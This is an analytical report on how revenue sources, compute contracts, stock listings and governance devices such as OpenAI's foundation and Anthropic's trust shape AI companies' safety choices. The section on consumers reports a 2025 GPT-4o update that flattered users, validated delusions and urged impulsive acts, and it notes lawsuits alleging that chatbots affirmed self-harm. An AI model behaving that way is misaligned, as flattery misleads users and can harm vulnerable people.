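Askell and colleagues explain that companies in most industries have three financial reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous products or pay less for them, courts make companies compensate people they injure, and regulators can impose penalties. Drug companies gain by being first to market, but they do not usually skip safety tests to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that these three pressures are stronger in established industries.

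Customers can only punish a developer for harms they know about. A business will notice if an AI model deletes its files, and it can switch to another supplier, but it cannot see a small chance that the same model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Even if it knew of the risk, the victims would mostly be other people, so the business would have little reason to pay for better safeguards.

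Customers' demand for safety helps protect outsiders when the same fault endangers both. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault that threatened pedestrians as well as drivers, who want good brakes for their own sake. But a criminal who uses an AI model wants it to have fewer safeguards, and an honest customer may find those safeguards a nuisance.

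Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so preventing the accident would be worth up to $10 billion to society. The developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance may not cover the remaining damage. Anthropic told investors it might be unable to insure itself adequately against claims over its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

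Regulators can require precautions before anyone is hurt, which matters most when the damage would be irreversible. But they struggle to measure how dangerous a model is, and AI companies can move to countries with weaker rules. If capability suddenly jumped, lost sales and lawsuits would probably come too late to influence the developer.

One company's accident can also hurt its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to want careful rivals. It also means that a careless company bears only part of the damage it causes.

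Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit so that they can study a bad case, but they do not believe it. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

### What each business model rewards

AI developers pay for their work in different ways, and each way makes some harms more expensive to the developer than others.

| Source of money | What brings in more of it | Harm the developer has most reason to prevent | Harm it has less reason to prevent |
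|---|---|---|---|
| Business subscriptions and metered access | More work done by its models | Errors and leaks that hurt customers | Misuse against strangers |
| Consumer products, with or without advertising | More users who spend more time | Scandals that drive users away | Harm that users enjoy or do not notice |
| Open-weight models, with income from other products | Wide adoption | Faults in the developer's own paid services | Misuse of downloaded copies |
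| Investment in research, with no product | Investors' confidence in a future breakthrough | Theft of its research | Faults that only users would find |

Many companies combine several of these. OpenAI, for example, sells to both consumers and businesses.

### Business customers

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, many of which pay by usage. This made it easier to release Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic already supplied organisations through contracts and accounts, so it could choose who got the model and cut off anyone who misused it. Large companies that maintain important software were also the kind of customer it wanted. Such a release would have been harder to organise and less profitable for a developer whose users were mostly anonymous members of the public.

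Metered access also rewards frequent releases. Anthropic said in a draft prospectus, the document a company gives potential investors before selling shares, that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

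A few large customers can have a lot of influence over a developer. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025, or more than $500 million each on average, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The disputed Pentagon contract was worth $200 million in total, so refusing a similar demand from either customer could have cost Anthropic much more, at least before the government also threatened Anthropic's other business.

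### Consumers and flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes user reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

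In a statement quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Competition for consumers can explain both the mistake and the quick correction. People often enjoy praise, so a company that learns from their immediate reactions may end up with a model that pleases them without helping them. But this update went so far that users complained in public, and OpenAI risked losing them. Advertising strengthens the incentive to please, because a company can show more adverts to people who stay longer. But the problem can arise without adverts, since ChatGPT had none in April 2025.

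Milder flattery might have lasted much longer, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be a loyal customer and never complain. Lawsuits can make such harm expensive for developers even if customers don't complain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), families have sued OpenAI and Google, claiming that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by relatives who then died by suicide. If the families win, developers will have a stronger reason to protect vulnerable users, but the lawsuits began only after people had died.

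### Free models that support another business

A company can give away a model's weights and earn money from something else. Alibaba, for instance, sells cloud computing, and a popular free model can bring it customers. The company has good reason to protect the service it runs on its own computers, because a failure there would lose it customers. It has less reason to prevent misuse of copies that other people run, because it doesn't earn money from them and can't switch them off.

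By June 2026, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, had not published safety frameworks. This is partly because a company that relies on releases to attract attention has a lot to lose by promising to hold back unsafe models, and because its customers can add their own safeguards. But the institute also found that these companies largely left safety to Chinese regulators, which they might have done even if they had kept their weights private.

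Income from another business can also make it easier for a developer to delay a model. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or cloud computing keeps that income while it waits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides their models.

### Research without a product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 to build superintelligence with safety as its top priority. In its first two years, SSI released no product and gave no public demonstration, but investors valued it at about $32 billion, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). SSI could keep its systems off the market because no customers were waiting for them.

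SSI still needed computing power. On 27 July 2026 it announced an investment from Nvidia and access to new Nvidia computers, which should increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia reportedly invested several billion dollars, and SSI had earlier raised more than $3 billion from other investors, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Nvidia agreed only after SSI gave it rare access to SSI's secret research.

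In July, Exame still described SSI as promising no release in the near future. But in August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI planned to launch its first language model within days.

SSI's business model removes the pressure to please customers, but the company must still satisfy the people who pay for its computers. A developer that works in secret, without users or outside testers, also has fewer chances to discover faults, and the public has little evidence that its systems are safer than anyone else's.

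### How computing contracts limit later choices

Developers must arrange for chips and data centres long before they know how well their models will sell. Anthropic's contracts restrict it more than a lack of cash does. By June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had about $132 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

At the end of September, Anthropic had promised to pay about $901 billion, almost all of it for computing power and infrastructure. About $71 billion was due within 12 months and $452 billion by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). Anthropic cannot cancel most of its large cloud contracts, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses what it has ordered. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, so its income could fall while its bills stayed the same.

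Anthropic can still afford a short delay. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $8 billion every six weeks, and it can keep selling existing models while it postpones training a new one. It can use the computing power it has already paid for to serve customers or study safety. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

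A long halt in growth would be much harder. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion. It also has about $235 billion in hand, including the money from its share sale. Together, these would cover the $452 billion due by then but leave only about $70 billion for staff and all other costs over more than four years. Anthropic would still owe about $450 billion more. This rough estimate is probably too optimistic, because customers might leave for rivals with newer models.

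Shorter contracts would leave Anthropic freer to change its plans, but they cost more. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than under long-term contracts. This was mainly why its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic's suppliers also have a financial interest in its growth. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven sell chips or computing power, so they tend to earn more when AI companies train and run larger models. These shares carry no votes, so the suppliers are more likely to exert any pressure through prices and contracts.

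Some companies that supply AI developers with computing power also compete with them. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might favour their own AI models when they set prices or allocate computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that this will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

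### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors what could reduce the value of those shares. Anthropic therefore had to warn that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, Tech Trenches reports.

In a draft prospectus described by Wang and Soni, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The company said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety, but did not say how much it spent on safety. It had previously disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power during a sample week in July. It also told investors that it expected the market to reward reliable and secure AI.

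According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wants the law to slow that process. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic would fall less far behind its rivals if every frontier company had to observe a waiting period than if it adopted one alone.

Anthropic's calls for restraint came between product launches and steps towards selling its shares:

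| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI progress |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Its prospectus discloses a delay of more than a month in pretraining |
| 9 November | It releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the six-week delay and proposes a law |

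Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's warnings serve its fundraising, but concedes it cannot prove anyone timed them. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any essay would appear close to a launch. The dates are better evidence about which delays Anthropic can afford. It postponed a model that would have earned money only months later, and continued to release products that earn money now. However, it has also held back the general release of some newer models until it can better detect misuse, which may cost it sales sooner.

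### How the shares moved

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay.

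The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors reward caution. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors also already knew about a delay from the prospectus. Even if the delay cost Anthropic six weeks of revenue, which is unlikely, the loss would be about $8 billion, or 0.6% of its market value of about $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading. An effect that small would be impossible to detect on a day when the price moved by almost 16%.

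It does show that a cautious announcement does not have to make the share price collapse. A year-long delay, or one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers, would be a much harder test.

### Why OpenAI is waiting

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. On 12 September, Sam Altman ruled out going public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. Later that month, he said the company would not rush to list until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026).

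A private company does not have to report constantly to public shareholders or face a fall in its share price after each delay. In June, OpenAI said that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company.

Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its public listing. In August, before Altman's statements, its finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027, though she did not rule out an earlier date. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it did not urgently need the money, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). It was already considering a delay in June, when SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply after listing, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut*.

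OpenAI also depends on investors while it stays private. It lost $39 billion in 2025 and has raised money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. Many of its other backers, such as hedge funds and pension funds, are the kinds of investor that would buy its shares after a listing, according to Marketplace. In October OpenAI was trying to raise more money before Anthropic's listing, and told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. OpenAI was asking private investors, too, to judge it partly by how much its sales had grown since its latest model came out.

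A stock market listing can help outsiders hold a company to account. Anthropic had to disclose its computing contracts and its training delay in its prospectus, so the public can compare what it tells investors with what it says about safety. The public cannot do this for OpenAI because its filing is still confidential.

### Do business models predict safety ratings?

The Future of Life Institute published its latest ratings of nine AI companies in July 2026. Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

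| Company | Score | Main source of money | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Business subscriptions and metered access | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Consumer and business subscriptions | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Google's advertising and other products | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Advertising | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Paid services around open-weight models | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Cloud computing | No |
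| xAI | 0.65 | SpaceX's other businesses and subscriptions | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Its owner's money and metered access | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Paid services around open-weight models | No |

Open-weight developers seem to score worse. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral average 0.64, compared with 2.32 for the top three. But business models leave much of the variation unexplained. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, yet their scores are far apart. Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in about half a year, while its main source of income stayed the same.

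Some of the gap comes from how the institute compiles its ratings. Companies that answered its survey average 1.83 and the others 0.58. Answering is one of the indicators, and it lets a company describe practices that outsiders cannot see. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the ratings are more useful for comparing how companies are governed than how safe their products are. Mistral told AFP that the method does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. For example, one indicator is whether a developer stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is much harder once users have the weights.

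The companies also differ in other ways that are hard to separate from how they earn money. Three of the four low-scoring open-weight developers are Chinese and work under different regulations. The companies with the most capable models have more dangerous abilities to test for and more money to spend on testing them. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, so their beliefs may explain its high score better than its sales to businesses do. Nine companies are too few for any statistical method to separate these causes reliably.

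The companies' business models made little visible difference to whether they stood by their promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some pointed to what their competitors might do, and all four face competition however they earn their money.

The industry was weakest at preparing for existential risks, such as losing control of advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+. Askell and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to expect low grades, since customers and investors rarely pay a company more for preventing a disaster that may never happen and would mostly hurt other people.

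## Can ownership and company rules protect cautious decisions?

Customers, suppliers and investors press an AI company to keep going, so some founders have tried to bind their companies to a public purpose in advance. The table lists five measures that OpenAI or Anthropic has used and a sixth, the Windfall Clause, that researchers have proposed.

| Device | What it does | Who holds the power | How to undo it |
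|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity appoints the company's directors | The charity's board | The board gives up control and state officials do not object |
| Profit cap | Limits what each investor can earn | The charity, which gets the rest | The charity and investors agree on new terms |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit | The directors | Shareholders vote to drop the purpose |
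| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect most of Anthropic's directors | The trustees | Enough founders and employees vote together |
| Stop-and-assist promise | The company helps a careful rival that is close to success | The company itself | The company decides that no rival qualifies |
| Windfall Clause | The company gives away part of any extreme profits | Whoever can enforce the contract | The parties renegotiate, or the profits move to another company |

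### OpenAI's early promises

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to make advanced AI benefit humanity. A nonprofit has no owners who can claim its profits, but it also cannot sell shares, and OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations would buy. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

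The cap reduced investors' interest only in extreme profits. Until investors reached the cap, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to them as in any other company.

The stop-and-assist promise came from OpenAI's 2018 charter. Dario Amodei wrote most of it while working there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The charter suggested that OpenAI might typically stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it once that rival had a better-than-even chance of building human-level AI within two years. It left the details to separate agreements.

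OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. If rivals believed such promises, they would have less reason to cut corners. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind a rival's victory less. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and no outsider can enforce the promise. OpenAI has not publicly applied it to any competitor, including Anthropic, which Dario Amodei now runs.

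Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they become a sizeable share of the world economy. For example, a company might promise 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. The company would owe nothing on a $1 trillion profit, but it would owe about $160 billion on a $2 trillion profit.

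A company gives up little by signing such a promise while profits of that size look unlikely. Once it owed $160 billion, it would have a strong reason to try to avoid paying. The clause would also make winning the race slightly less valuable, but it gives nobody power over what the company trains or releases.

Anthropic chose a different way to share its gains when it said in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for charities and possibly for people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fund spreads the benefits more widely, but it also gives good causes a stake in the company's growth.

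### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

TIME attributes Altman's return to pressure from OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, from venture capitalists, and from OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. If they had left, the board would have kept OpenAI's name, contracts and models but lost nearly all the people who could build new models.

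These events show that a board can have the legal authority to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it. They are weaker evidence about how a safety decision would fare. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. The directors also told employees very little about their reasons. Staff might have reacted differently if the board had kept Altman, blocked one dangerous model, and given them evidence they could examine.

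### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI later wanted to become a more conventional company. Under its earlier proposals, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants, with little real control over the business. But a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court if it does not. OpenAI therefore needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. They accepted a revised plan in October 2025 on several conditions:

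- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not investors' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand stronger safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to how it is governed.

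OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider its public purpose. It also dropped the profit caps. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

The foundation gave up the most in the case OpenAI had designed the caps for, which was very large payouts. If the caps had let investors and employees take a total of $500 billion, the old terms would have given the foundation nothing until the company had paid out that much, and everything after that. With 26% of the shares, it gets 26% of every payout. It does better with the shares only if the company pays out less than about $676 billion in total. At $2 trillion, it would get $520 billion instead of $1.5 trillion. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years,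 which would recover part of the difference.

The foundation's control has a weak point too, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Stokel-Walker interviewed Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, who thinks the terms protect the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she says of these directors that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

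Two appointments reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Altman or someone he chooses still normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but there is no public record of it doing so. It also depends on employees to report problems, which they may be less willing to do since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

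### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board three years after he helped found it. In 2024 he sued Altman and OpenAI, claiming that they had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a nonprofit. He asked the court to reverse the conversion and order $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict also does not settle whether donors have any right to challenge such a conversion.

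A victory for Musk might have weakened some of the new protections because, as The Next Web points out, reversing the conversion would have cast doubt on whether California could still enforce its safety conditions. Public officials have so far protected OpenAI's mission more effectively than Musk, a founder and donor. They set their conditions before the conversion took effect, while Musk asked a court to undo it afterwards. California has since sued OpenAI over its safety record.

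### Anthropic's public purpose

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) defines that purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status mostly allows directors to be cautious without requiring it. If directors delay a model, shareholders cannot easily argue that profit should have come first. But American courts already let the directors of ordinary companies make most business decisions as they see fit, so the difference is largest when somebody offers to buy the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell it for cash must generally seek the best price, while those of a public benefit corporation can also consider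 what the buyer would do with its technology. If directors neglect the company's public purpose, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, and they may not want to.

Shareholders can also abandon a public purpose. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its plan to become a public benefit corporation under pressure from investors, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*.

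### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its seven co-founders have jointly held a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many other shares the company issues. Ordinary shares carry the remaining 49.9%. These votes elect three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

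Outside investors therefore cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. A fund that bought a tenth of the ordinary voting shares would have about 5% of the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

The founders decide by majority how to use their share, so four of them can outvote Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

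### What the trust can still do

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and initially gave it the power to elect one of the company's five directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees were due to gain the power to elect a majority of the board as time passed and the company raised more money. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees themselves.

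The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to vote against it, or replace them with others who would. The trust also receives advance warning of some major steps, which gives the trustees time to act through the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these steps include handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

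The trust is entitled to elect four of the seven directors, but this may give it less control than it appears to. Zinner notes that one of those seats requires an additional approval and that the other three are not a majority. One of the trust's seats had been empty since May, so in early October the board had three of the trust's directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so management could have won an evenly split vote.

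The trustees' independence is also open to question. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but others may now see the trust as a route to a senior job there. His departure left the trust with two vacancies, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs filled one in October. He joined the heads of a health charity and a security think tank, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks chosen for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

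### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a legal account that calls this a "failsafe" for shareholders.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust in the new structure. Non-founder employees receive shares that vote only on certain protections, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. This favours people who will not keep the profits themselves, although they may still want their charities to receive as much as possible.

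The founders' special share and the employees' shares will expire once enough founders have left, which would make the trust much stronger. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic would also switch to a staggered board, in which directors' terms end in different years so that nobody can replace them all at once.

In October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check all of the trust's rules. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, describes the trust as able to block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed.

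There is no public record of the trust overruling Anthropic's management. Amodei made the company's most visible decisions to hold back, such as the six-week training delay, so they do not show what the trustees would do if he wanted to go faster. For now, the structure does much more to help cautious founders resist impatient investors than to protect the public if those founders stop being cautious.

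### When employees and investors can leave

After Altman's return, Anthropic's customers and investors asked whether the same thing could happen there. Its chief lawyer, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic's rules differ from OpenAI's, but no rule can stop employees from resigning. Sceptics conclude that a board has power only until staff and investors can leave together, because most of an AI company's value depends on people and money the board cannot keep.

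Whether employees leave depends on what the board has done and where they can go. Suppose an engineer has shares worth $4 million, most of which the company will take back if the engineer resigns soon. If the board delays a model and the share price falls by 5%, the engineer loses $200,000 by staying and far more by leaving. But if the board dismisses a popular chief executive, and a rival offers to hire everyone and replace their shares, leaving costs almost nothing. Staying could cost nearly the full $4 million if everyone else goes, so each resignation gives the remaining staff another reason to resign.

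OpenAI's directors faced the second situation in 2023. Most decisions about testing, access or a delay of a few weeks are closer to the first, so a rule that fails in a crisis can still matter at other times. Such a rule may also work without anyone invoking it, because managers who expect a safety committee to reject a release may delay it themselves.

That last effect is hard to check, because a committee that never overrules anyone may have great influence or none. The best evidence that rules matter outside a crisis comes from OpenAI's restructuring, because its earlier proposals show roughly what it would have done without the attorneys general. The foundation kept control of the company's board, and its safety committee gained an explicit power to halt releases. No comparable evidence about Anthropic's trust is public.

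Anthropic's investors would find it harder to force a reversal than OpenAI's did, because they can sell their shares to somebody else but cannot take back the money Anthropic has already raised. A falling share price would still hurt employees, many of whom have their savings in Anthropic stock. Suppliers hold non-voting shares, but their contracts give them other rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw further financing. Zinner found no evidence that they had used these rights to pressure the company.

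### What makes a rule hard to reverse

OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience suggests several features that help a rule survive:

- Outside consent. The profit caps ended when OpenAI and its investors agreed on new terms, but the nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general also had a say. A company can create a similar check by giving an outside organisation a "golden share", which carries no ordinary ownership but can veto specific breaches of the mission.
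- A narrow power. Halting one release leaves the chief executive and staff in place, so it gives them less reason to leave than a dismissal does. OpenAI's committee has this power in writing. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to its board.
- Independent overseers. They should own no shares in the company, hold no other post there and be unable to take one soon afterwards.
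- Published terms. Outsiders can notice a breach only if they know the rule.
- An early start. Investors who accept a restriction when they buy their shares have less reason to fight it later. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that a company that waits too long may be unable to change its structure without upsetting powerful backers.
- The same rule at rival companies. Employees cannot escape a restriction by changing jobs if their next employer has to follow it too. No company can arrange this alone, but a law can.

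A company can go further and hand its ownership to a trust that exists only to serve a purpose, as the clothing company Patagonia did. Foundations have also long controlled the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the engineering company Bosch. But investors are wary of such structures, and a frontier AI company needs far more outside money than Patagonia. Making the rules hard for investors to change also makes them just as hard for anyone else to correct if the founders define safety badly or the trustees turn out to be careless.
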